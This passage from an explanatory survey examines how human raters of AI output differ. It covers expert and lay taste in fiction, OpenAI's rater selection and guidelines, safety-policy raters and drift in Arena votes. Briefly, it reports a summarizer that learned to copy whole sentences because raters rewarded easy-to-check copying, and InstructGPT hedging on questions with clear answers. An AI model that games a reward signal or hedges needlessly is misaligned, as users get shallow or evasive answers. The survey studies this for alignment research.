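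Written reasons are also imperfect evidence, because people cannot always explain their choices accurately. Experts have spent years learning to talk about prose, so some of the difference between their reasons and those of lay readers may lie in vocabulary. A lay reader who writes "it flows" might be responding to the same sentence rhythm that an expert would name.

### Giving every reader their own weights

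If differences of taste are differences in weights, a researcher could try to estimate the weights from people's choices without asking for reasons. This is the approach of Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*. They start from a formula for how much reader j values text i:

U_j(x_i) = Σ_f w_jf · x_if

Here x_if is how much of feature f is in text i, w_jf is the weight reader j gives that feature, and Σ means the sum over all features. Suppose one story scores 3 for ease of reading and 1 for varied rhythm, and another scores 1 and 3. A reader with weights of 2 for ease and 1 for rhythm values the stories at 7 and 5. A second reader who agrees with those scores but has the opposite weights values the stories at 5 and 7.

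Marco and colleagues used a computer to measure 17 features of 1,471 texts, such as sentence length, reading difficulty, variety of topics, and how much the emotional tone varies over a story. The texts came from five existing datasets, and 101 people had rated them.

| Readers | Human-written texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | A small fine-tuned model |
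| 10 crowd workers | Stories by ordinary writers | Ten early text generators |
| 10 creative writing students | Stories by writing students | Twelve language models |
| 7 critics and professional writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 |
| 6 literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 |

For each reader, the researchers combined all the ratings of a text into one score and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. This removes most differences in acceptance threshold, since a harsh reader's favorite and a lenient reader's favorite both end up at 1. They then formed every pair of texts to which the reader had given different scores, and subtracted one text's features from the other's. They trained a separate random forest for each reader to predict the preferred text from those differences. A random forest is a large collection of decision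 trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the difference in sentence length is above 5. The researchers recorded how much each feature helped the trees separate preferred texts from rejected ones, and used these importance scores as stand-ins for the weights.

An algorithm that groups similar profiles, without information on who was an expert, then divided the readers into two clusters. Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one, where sentence length, sentence complexity, vocabulary and reading difficulty mattered most. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other, where variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more. The creative writing students were spread across both.

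Experts and lay readers did not judge the same texts in any of the five datasets, so the effect of expertise is hard to separate from the effect of the texts. The business students compared a small model's synopses with lightly edited ones from film databases, and preferred the AI text 58% of the time. The critics compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* and preferred the AI text 2% of the time, but many business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* fiction.

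The confounding affects the estimated weights too. A feature can help to predict choices only if it varies among the texts a reader saw. Pron's synopses averaged 0.05 on the scale for emotional tone, while GPT-4's were far more cheerful, averaging 0.78. The experts preferred Pron's work about 87% of the time. Any feature that distinguishes Pron's synopses from GPT-4's will predict most of those choices, even if no expert cared about it. Two people who rate the same dataset may therefore get similar profiles because they read the same texts.

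The creative writing students are the best evidence that the clusters don't only reflect differences between datasets, since they all read from one collection and still fell into different clusters. But each student rated only 13 stories, fewer than the number of features, so their individual profiles are unlikely to be reliable.

Treating the importance scores as tastes raises some smaller problems. A score can show that sentence length mattered to a reader, but not whether the reader wanted longer or shorter sentences. Marco and colleagues infer the direction from the average features of the texts each group tended to prefer. Some of the vocabulary figures they use for this are negative, which their own definition of the measure does not allow, so the claim that lay readers favored a richer vocabulary needs caution. The random forest also predicted choices better than logistic regression,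 which corresponds directly to the formula's weighted sum, so readers may not simply add up qualities. For example, a reader might like a long sentence in a comic monologue but find it tiresome in a chase scene.

Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data is observational and that establishing causes would require experiments that change one feature at a time. Their formula clearly describes what a difference in taste would be. The evidence that experts and lay readers differ in this way comes mainly from Chakrabarty and colleagues, because both groups in their study read the same excerpts.

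### Why writers marked down recognizable AI prose

The writers gave specific objections to the prompted excerpts. For example, GPT-4o's version of the Tulathimutte scene compared the weeks after the email to an overcooked noodle and ended with a statement that the story had no villain and no fight. All three writers who judged it preferred the human version. Two called the noodle a bad metaphor. Two complained that the ending repeated or explained what the passage had already made clear, and the third objected to its clichés.

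Some of these faults break rules taught in writing programs. Prose that spells out its own meaning breaks "show, don't tell", and prose that sounds like every other chatbot breaks "find your voice". Chakrabarty and Dhillon trace these two rules, which are among the best known, through the history of those programs. Experts from another literary tradition might be more forgiving of both faults.

Experience may shape the writers' preferences as much as doctrine does. All the writers had taught undergraduates and had presumably read many clichés. A phrase becomes a cliché through repetition, so someone who reads little fiction may find the image fresh and rather good. Clichés therefore fall somewhere between a difference of taste and an error that lay readers miss. A researcher could test which they are closer to by marking the clichés before lay readers choose and seeing whether their choices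 change.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how recognizable the AI prose was using Pangram, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for signs of AI authorship. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones. As the score rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the predicted chance of choosing an excerpt for its quality fell from 69% to 31% among the writers and rose from 44% to 56% among general readers.

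This is weaker evidence about AI style than it may seem, because nearly all the human excerpts scored close to 0 and nearly all the AI excerpts close to 1. A penalty for high scores therefore largely restates the preference for human text. The analysis of clichés is more informative. The researchers measured the share of each excerpt's words that belonged to clichés, and estimated that this accounted for about 16% of the link between detector scores and the writers' choices. Adding two other features raised the figure to about 25%. The measurements apparently did not capture most of what the writers disliked, such as strained metaphors and over-explanation.

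Human feedback may be partly responsible for the style. Marco and colleagues cite earlier work in which aligning models with human preferences lowered a measure of the models' originality by about 30%. If lay raters supplied much of that feedback, a reward model could have learned to favor the prose that the writers rejected, though neither study tested this.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning on an author's books removed most signs of AI authorship. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new excerpts as AI-written, and clichés no longer explained a significant part of the writers' choices. The writers now preferred the AI excerpt 58% of the time (confidence interval 52% to 64%). All three writers who had rejected GPT-4o's first attempt at the Tulathimutte scene preferred the fine-tuned version to the same human excerpt, mostly for its voice.

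This reversal makes it less likely that the earlier result came from loyalty to peers. The judges' own peers wrote the human excerpts, so the judges might have recognized and favored their colleagues' way of writing, but that bias should have helped the human excerpts in both conditions. The judges seem to have objected to the models' default prose rather than to all machine-written text.

The writers might have chosen differently if they had known which texts were AI-generated. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and showed them cases where they or their peers had preferred AI text. Several were shaken, and some questioned their own criteria. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability", which is closer to how the lay judges described their choices. In blind judgments, readers respond only to the words, but they may also care who wrote them. In the business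 students' dataset, people gave a synopsis lower ratings when told that AI had written it.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. In the smaller study, with 131 lay judges, the remaining difference of 6.7 percentage points in majority votes was not statistically significant, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon concluded that the groups had converged. In the study with 516 general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a clear difference of 12 points in individual choices, with general readers still favoring the AI text more strongly than the writers did.

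Fine-tuning also changed the writers' preferences far more than the general readers'. For GPT-4o's excerpts, it raised the writers' chance of choosing the AI text from 19% to 58%, and the general readers' from 62% to 70%. The comparison is rough, because the prompted excerpts imitated 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30, and the researchers had GPT-4o correct the grammar of the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. But a developer who had asked only general readers would have seen a modest improvement to prose those readers already preferred, and would have had little reason to suspect that expert readers had disliked the earlier version.

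## How training, guidelines and professional role shape judgments

The writers who objected to chatbot prose had learned some of their standards in graduate school. Professional raters usually learn theirs from the developer, which writes guidelines defining a good answer, trains recruits to recognize one, and keeps those who do so reliably. This process removes people who misread or rush the task, but it can also remove careful raters whose preferences differ from the developer's.

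### From recruit to trained rater

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI prepared raters to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers and a few hired raters first compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements. The researchers then wrote instructions for a larger group. New recruits were paid to practice on a shared set of summary pairs, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

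The checks continued once the real work began. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they differed. The researchers also rated some pairs themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video. They dismissed the lowest-performing raters. In a later project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work, and the first rater could reply.

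*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers also screened candidates before hiring them to work on InstructGPT, a model that learned to follow a wide range of instructions. Candidates flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote replies to sensitive requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels on the first two tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third, but they treated these as loose cutoffs and used their judgment to make the final choice. They hired about 40 people.

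A cutoff like this can greatly change who ends up in a pool. Suppose 100 recruits all read carefully. Fifty of them weigh accuracy and brevity as the researchers do, and agree with the researchers on 80% of pairs. The other 50 care more about brevity and agree on 60%. On a test of 50 pairs with a 75% cutoff, about 41 of the first group will pass, and usually no more than one of the second. A recruit who shares the researchers' values but reads carelessly might also agree on only 60% of pairs, so the score alone wouldn't show whether a recruit had different values or was careless. To find out, a developer would have to ask recruits for their reasons.

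### What guidelines change

Guidelines most directly affect how much weight raters give to each quality of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when producing the training data. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Raters could still favor a less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. A rater who followed the instructions at both stages could therefore choose opposite answers to the same prompt.

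A rule like this would change the choice of the physician who noticed the double dose but still preferred the warm reply. If the guidelines raise the penalty for a wrong dose from 1 point to 3, and warmth is still worth 2 points to that physician, the warm reply scores −1 and the terse one 0. The chance of picking the terse reply then rises from 27% to 73%. The rule makes no difference to a lay rater who does not recognize the overdose.

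Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items that called for expertise they lacked. This helps when raters can tell that they lack it, as they easily can with a question about tax treaties but may not with one about a common painkiller.

Guidelines can also set how much error raters may accept. When Stiennon and colleagues had raters score the accuracy of summaries from 1 to 7, a summary that stated anything absent from the original post, however minor, could get no more than 5, so even lenient raters had to mark it down.

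Instructions to raters sometimes have unintended effects. InstructGPT tended to hedge even when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed several outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. The researchers did not test this by changing the instruction and retraining the model.

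### How closely raters matched researchers, 2019 to 2022

In its early papers, OpenAI measured how often raters agreed with the researchers who had hired them. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. In a later paper, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, for which chance agreement is about 50%. Converting the agreement rates to kappa makes them roughly comparable, although choosing among four texts is a different task from choosing between two.

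| Task | Researchers with each other | Raters with researchers | Raters with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest of four story continuations (2019) | 62% (κ 0.49) | 44% (κ 0.25) | 38% (κ 0.17) |
| Best of four summaries (2019) | 61% (κ 0.48) | 38% (κ 0.17) | 46% (κ 0.28) |
| Better of two summaries (2020) | 73% (κ 0.46) | 77% (κ 0.54) | 72% (κ 0.44) |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between raters and researchers, but the table in its appendix lists them as agreement between pairs of raters. Either way, the raters agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

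Ziegler and colleagues gave raters short instructions and some worked examples. The instructions for summaries penalized false statements but did not mention copying. The model trained on the raters' choices learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. By the researchers' count, copying kept the summaries accurate for 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles. But the researchers wanted more than accuracy, and they suspected that some raters looked mainly for copied text because it is quick to check.

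They blamed part of the problem on retraining the reward model continually as new labels came in. By the time anyone identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels were already in use. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead. Stiennon and colleagues did so, and added the longer instructions, feedback and regular contact with raters.

Agreement between raters and researchers then rose to 77% (±2 points), compared with 73% (±4 points) among the researchers themselves. Given those margins, the raters may not really have matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. Both figures come from one subset of the data, which contained only summaries by a single model. For the data that trained the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time on average, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient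 raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The team changed the instructions, the feedback and the pace of work together, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison with 2019 which of them mattered most.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from raters' inconsistency. Where three raters judged the same pair, the majority choice matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If all the raters' mismatches had been independent mistakes on equally difficult pairs, the majority would have matched about 81% of the time. The shortfall may mean that raters shared some standards that the researchers did not, that some pairs were close to a toss-up even for the researchers, or both.

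Stricter selection may not make raters agree more. In the InstructGPT project, screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3%. The screening tested for sensitivity to harmful content and agreement with researchers, which don't necessarily make raters more alike. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 by about the same margin as the screened group, so the model had not learned tastes peculiar to the 40 people who trained it.

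Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', because they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases. They call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the resulting model.

Anthropic, another AI developer, published a large set of preference pairs in 2022. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students rejudge 720 of them. The students attended a one-hour training session, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Two students judged each pair and could choose either answer or neither. They made the same choice 59% of the time (κ of 0.40) and opposite choices 19% of the time. When both picked a winner, they therefore agreed at most 76% of the time, and probably a little less. That is close to the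 72% to 73% agreement among OpenAI's much more heavily trained raters. This suggests that people can reach ordinary levels of agreement without detailed guidelines, but it does not show that such guidelines are useless, because the pairs were different and students on one course may think alike.

The question format also affected the students' judgments. The same students scored each answer separately at another time. The preference implied by a student's scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, though it contradicted that choice outright in only 12% of cases. The pairs that caused the most disagreement mostly differed between the two formats, so a developer can change which pairs look controversial by changing the rating format.

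### Trained staff and members of the public

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of raters more directly in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. One group was made up of highly educated in-house raters who had gone through several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and other subjects, and could call either answer better or the two equal.

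The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie, so most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to matter. Training might make people stricter about small faults, or more willing to overlook trivial ones, but Yan and colleagues do not report which group called more ties.

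The paper's main text calls the internal group "domain experts", but its appendix describes training in rating, not in any subject. The two groups also differed in education, so the study cannot isolate the effect of training. The study does not report which answers were objectively correct, although it could have done so for the mathematics questions.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two human groups had disagreed about them. GPT-4 agreed with the trained internal group on 64% of the pairs and with the external group on 44%. It may have agreed more often with the internal group because that group was right more often, or because it had learned similar standards. Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the 70% from the human comparison as if it showed that AI raters are less reliable, but the two figures are not comparable because the 85 pairs were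 deliberately chosen to be difficult.

### Safety policies and a wider public

Some trained raters apply a safety policy, a developer's written rules about which outputs it will not allow. They decide whether an image or answer breaks a rule, not whether they find it offensive. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) compared such policy raters with a broad range of people and published the results as the DIVE dataset.

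The images came from an open online challenge in which participants searched for harmless-looking prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe images. Five policy raters had already judged each image and its prompt. The researchers chose 1,000 of these pairs and showed them to 637 people, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person scored about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful others might find it.

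The policy raters often passed images that the wider pool considered harmful, especially images involving bias or stereotypes. An earlier paper on the project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), reports that 25% of images were judged safe by most policy raters but unsafe by the wider pool. The groups differed less over sexual and violent images, and the policy raters considered some violent images unsafe that the wider pool did not.

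The researchers deliberately chose pairs that had divided opinion, so the 25% does not measure how often policy raters miss harm in general. According to the 2024 paper's counts, a majority of policy raters had voted "unsafe" on 53% of the images in the original collection, but on only 24% of the 1,000 selected. The selection left out most of the images that the policy raters had unanimously flagged.

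The scoring also made the wider pool look stricter. Each person rated harm to themselves and harm to others, and the researchers kept the higher score, which was generally the one for harm to others. They then took the most common of these scores for each image. Whether the image counted as unsafe depended on the cutoff they chose on the five-point scale. The comparison could therefore record a disagreement even if a policy rater and a member of the public agreed that an image was mildly offensive.

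The gap for bias is harder to explain by the scoring method alone, because the same method produced smaller gaps for the other kinds of image. Policy raters may have followed rules that define bias too narrowly, or may have failed to recognize stereotypes about groups they knew little about. Rastogi and colleagues collected no demographic information about DIVE's policy raters, and they say they cannot separate the effect of policy knowledge from that of cultural background and experience. A researcher could do so by teaching the policy to a random half of the diverse pool and comparing the halves.

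Policy training does not always make raters more permissive. In an earlier dataset of text conversations, the official labels leaned more towards "unsafe" than the crowd's ratings did. Members of the public also disagree with each other. Agreement within DIVE's diverse pool was only 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa. Women gave higher personal harm scores than men, but if one score from each group were picked at random, the woman's would be higher only about 55% of the time. A developer that replaced its policy raters with a handful of volunteers would get different labels depending on which volunteers it recruited.

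### Do experts agree with each other?

Professionals in the same field agreed only modestly with one another when they ranked Chinese-to-English translations, looked for endorsement in counseling or judged the quality of literary excerpts (κ of 0.25 to 0.41). A developer therefore can't assume that any qualified person would give much the same labels. These figures don't show whether the professionals held different standards or applied similar ones inconsistently.

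Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size in business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years of experience. The study reports how well a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, could predict each expert's exact scores, but not how often the experts agreed.

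Without any information about the expert, the model predicted 34% of one expert's scores and 2% of another's. Lin and colleagues conclude that the experts evaluated proposals in very different ways. That may well be true, but the experts may also have differed in severity. If the model tends to give a 4 where a severe expert tends to give a 3, their scores will rarely match exactly, even if both would rank the proposals in the same order.

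The researchers also asked the experts to write down their criteria, and tested whether adding these made the model more accurate. They used model editing, which changes a small part of a model to insert particular information. Adding the stated criteria to basic facts about the expert's background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it slightly for one. For one of the seven, accuracy fell from 32% to 18%.

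Lin and colleagues suggest that much of experts' judgment is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot fully put it into words. A physician may sense that a reply is unsafe before working out which sentence caused the worry. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described how they thought they should judge instead of how they had judged. The editing technique may also handle general rules badly. The study used only one small model and one editing method, and a human colleague might have used the same criteria well.

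This is a practical problem for developers, who put experts' standards into written guidelines. Worked examples may convey what the rules leave out. A single scored example raised the model's average accuracy from 16% to 22%, but the gain depended heavily on which example the researchers used, and further examples brought smaller, less reliable gains. Stiennon and colleagues seem to have expected people to learn in a similar way. Their guidelines listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and told raters they would learn to weigh them against each other through practice and feedback.

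About three months later, Lin and colleagues asked the experts to score some proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The paper does not give the number of scores, which could be as few as eight based on these percentages. Because no score moved by more than a point, the order of many pairs of proposals might not have changed. The experts may have changed their standards, as raters can over months of work, or they may have been undecided between two neighboring scores both times.

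### Why high agreement can hide errors

Guidelines can make raters agree more often but choose worse answers. Suppose a developer tells the lay raters who miss the overdose to give much more weight to sympathy and detail, which raises the warm answer's value to them from 1 to 3. Two of these raters will then agree on 91% of such pairs, up from about 61%, but the share who choose the correct dose will fall from 27% to 5%.

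Discussion can have the same effect. When the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study discussed a comparison, their agreement reached about 95%. In some of those discussions, one person probably made the label more accurate by pointing out a mistake the other had missed, but in others one person may have given way on a matter of taste. Without a record of why each person changed their mind, a reader can't tell how many of the changes corrected an error.

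Test questions can measure accuracy only if the developer knows the right answers. In the project by Ziegler and colleagues, the data company Scale AI mixed benchmark questions in with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Most of the benchmark answers were ones that several trusted raters had agreed on, so a freelancer who noticed an error they had all missed would have lost marks. For medical answers, a developer could ask a pharmacist to change the dose in some correct answers, then count how many raters notice.

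## How raters' standards change over months of rating

A rater can pass a developer's tests in January and judge the same answers differently by June. Some of the change will be ordinary inconsistency, as when the experts who rescored business proposals after three months raised some scores and lowered others. Drift is a change over time in how the same rater or pool of raters judges the same material. It tends to move judgments in one direction, so extra labels from the same period don't average it out.

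Long before chatbots existed, researchers studying school writing tests noticed that raters' standards change. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished drift within a scoring session, when a rater gradually departs from the group's shared criteria, from differences between sessions. A change that builds over months is hard to attribute to tiredness, though tiredness may explain one that happens over an afternoon.

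Giving raters old items again without telling them can help distinguish drift from inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a common turn of phrase in research papers, two annotators each rejudged 80 items this way and kept their labels on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like inconsistency because drift would have moved most of them the same way. The other changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to show a direction. Yet that annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days, so 80 repeats may not be enough to detect a real change.

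Comparisons are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who has an 80% chance of choosing a particular answer each time they see a pair would repeat their choice that often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Standards probably don't change much in three days, so most of the changed choices were likely due to inconsistency.

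### Telling a changed rater from a changed task

A chatbot's ratings can fall over several months because raters become stricter, the developer changes the model without changing its name, different people start rating, or users ask harder questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier research showing that ChatGPT's underlying model handled some tasks differently in June 2023 than in March.

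Records of what people ask can also mislead. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 analysis by LMArena, the organization that runs Arena, shows a sharp drop in prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. Most of the drop came from LMArena's switch to a stricter AI prompt classifier.

To isolate a change in the raters, a researcher needs the same people to judge unchanged models over a long period, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Arena's voting records come close to this. Visitors write their own prompts and vote for an answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

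### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues used votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only pairs in which neither model should have changed. Some of these models were dated versions that the developer offered as fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314. Others were open-weight models, which their developers had released for anyone to download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. The researchers compared votes on each pair only with other votes on the same pair, so the arrival of new models could not directly affect the result.

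The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month and was 17.1% overall. The table shows the same trend for narrower sets of votes, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
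| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half the votes were on pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less, so the long-term trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping ones. In a month-by-month estimate, the share rose 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month, well below the main estimate of 1.71. Votes also turned abruptly harsher in the last week of the data, when traffic surged. Without that week, the main estimate falls to 1.56.

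The same change appears in the raw figures for the fourteen pairs that collected at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3% about five months later.

### Were the voters really the ones who changed?

To check whether harder prompts had produced the harsher votes, this study adjusted for each prompt's language and tags for seven kinds of difficulty. The trend barely changed. The public records include these features but not the prompt text. A single AI model had assigned the tags to all the prompts using the same criteria, so the study avoids the classifier problem that LMArena described. The best test would use identical prompts, but the data has only a rough substitute, which is prompts that recurred often. Votes on those prompts showed a similar trend of 1.61 points a month, but the estimate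 was too uncertain to rule out zero.

A fixed model can also behave differently if its host changes the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues therefore checked 40 models for changes in the length of their answers, and only 8 passed their test for stability. The trend was smaller for pairs of those eight. Hosting changes could therefore explain part of the main result, but the smaller trend could also reflect the different mix of models and dates in these pairs. The researchers found no sign that changes to the website's voting page explained the rise.

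The 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so standards did not rise just because skeptics replaced early enthusiasts. A stricter test, which compared votes by the same voter on the same pair more than a month apart, gave a rise of 2.30 points a month. That figure is based on only 11,642 votes, and its interval is too wide to show that the true rise was faster than 1.71.

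The site identified voters by network address, so everyone in an office or a university library might count as one voter, and a person who votes from home and from work would count as two. Some of the apparent change within a voter could therefore be a change in who was using the address.

Experience on the site seems to explain only part of the rise. In the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than people who had voted less. Experience may have made them stricter, but demanding people may also be more likely to keep voting. When the researchers followed the same voters and adjusted for how many votes each had already cast, the monthly rise fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. By August 2024, a first recorded vote was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad"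 than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. Those later newcomers had presumably become used to AI elsewhere.

### How the bar can rise without changing the ranking

Chen and colleagues describe each vote with three numbers. The quality of the two answers, as the voter sees them, is q_A and q_B. The voter's acceptance threshold is r. The voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls short:

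both are bad if max(q_A, q_B) < r

If both answers fall below the voter's threshold, the voter rejects both. Otherwise, the voter picks the better one. This simple version leaves out ties. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves a 6 out of 10 and the other a 4. The voter picks the first with a threshold of 5 but rejects both with a threshold of 7, while still thinking the first is better.

Suppose models A and B answer 90 questions. The better answer has a quality of 2 on 15 questions, 4 on 9 questions, and 6 or more on the other 66. In each group, A gives the better answer two thirds of the time. The table shows what happens if the voters' threshold rises from 3 to 5.

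| | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 15 | 24 |
| A wins | 50 | 44 |
| B wins | 25 | 22 |
| A's share of decisive votes | 67% | 67% |

Voters now reject both answers to 27% of the questions, up from 17%, but A still wins two thirds of the decisive votes, in which the voter chose one answer. This assumes that A's wins were spread evenly across the questions. If A had started with 50 wins, including all nine of the questions that dropped out, it would be left with 41 of 66 decisive votes, or 62%. The formula does not guarantee a stable ranking, so Chen and colleagues had to check whether it had stayed stable.

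In 2024, the model with the higher overall rating won about two thirds of the decisive votes, and that share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the 7.4 months of data, the confidence interval allows for a total change of at most about 1.9 points in either direction. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period.

The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onward it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Such a fall would occur if voters paid less attention or found the models harder to tell apart. But the early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so the fall is weak evidence of either. The claim of a stable ranking therefore rests on the 2024 data.

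A voter can become harder to please without raising their threshold. Someone who learns to read more closely, and now sees the answers as a 4 and a 2 instead of a 6 and a 4, will also reject both at a threshold of 5. A developer can't tell from the votes which change happened. They would want to know, because a lay rater who has learned to spot the double dose in the medicine example has become a better judge, while one who merely expects more from every answer has not.

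The steady ranking is weak evidence that voters did not become much better at noticing errors that weaker models made more often, because the stronger model should otherwise have started to win more. But the researchers identified the stronger model from the votes themselves, so its steady share shows only that voters kept broadly the same preferences, not that they preferred the more accurate answers.

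### Why voters may have become harder to please

Chen and colleagues favor an explanation from psychology called adaptation-level theory, in which people judge a thing against a reference point formed from everything similar they have experienced. As chatbots improve, the reference point rises and an unchanged chatbot seems worse. Votes across the whole site fit this explanation. An average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, with ties counted as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes in the last month, compared with 19.4% in the first.

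Raters' standards apparently do not rise after each good answer. Seeing a stronger model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, and when the researchers compared each person's votes only with that person's other votes, it made them very slightly milder. By contrast, *Marking consistency over time* (Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which school examiners marked poor work more harshly when it came just after good work.

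The data cannot confirm the adaptation account, because nobody recorded which AI systems the voters used elsewhere. The average quality of the models on Arena also rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. For example, people may have begun to rely on chatbots for more important work and needed better answers. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use stronger AI and others weaker AI before everyone rates the same saved answers.

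Their data ends in August 2024, and later figures from Arena show the opposite trend. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's votes, Gostev (2026) looked only at contests between the site's top 25 models. People rejected both answers in roughly 17% to 20% of votes until the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, and later to about 9%.

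The top 25 models keep changing, so these figures combine better answers with any change in raters' standards, and Gostev notes that users' prompts and expectations have changed as well. The figures therefore don't show that people became easier to please. Answers may have improved faster than standards rose, or standards may have stopped rising. Repeating the analysis on pairs of unchanged models from 2025 and 2026 would help settle this.

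### Drift among examiners

Examiners work under much closer control than Arena voters. They learn a common marking guide, and supervisors check their marks. Researchers have measured how examiners' standards drift for decades, often with the many-facet Rasch model.

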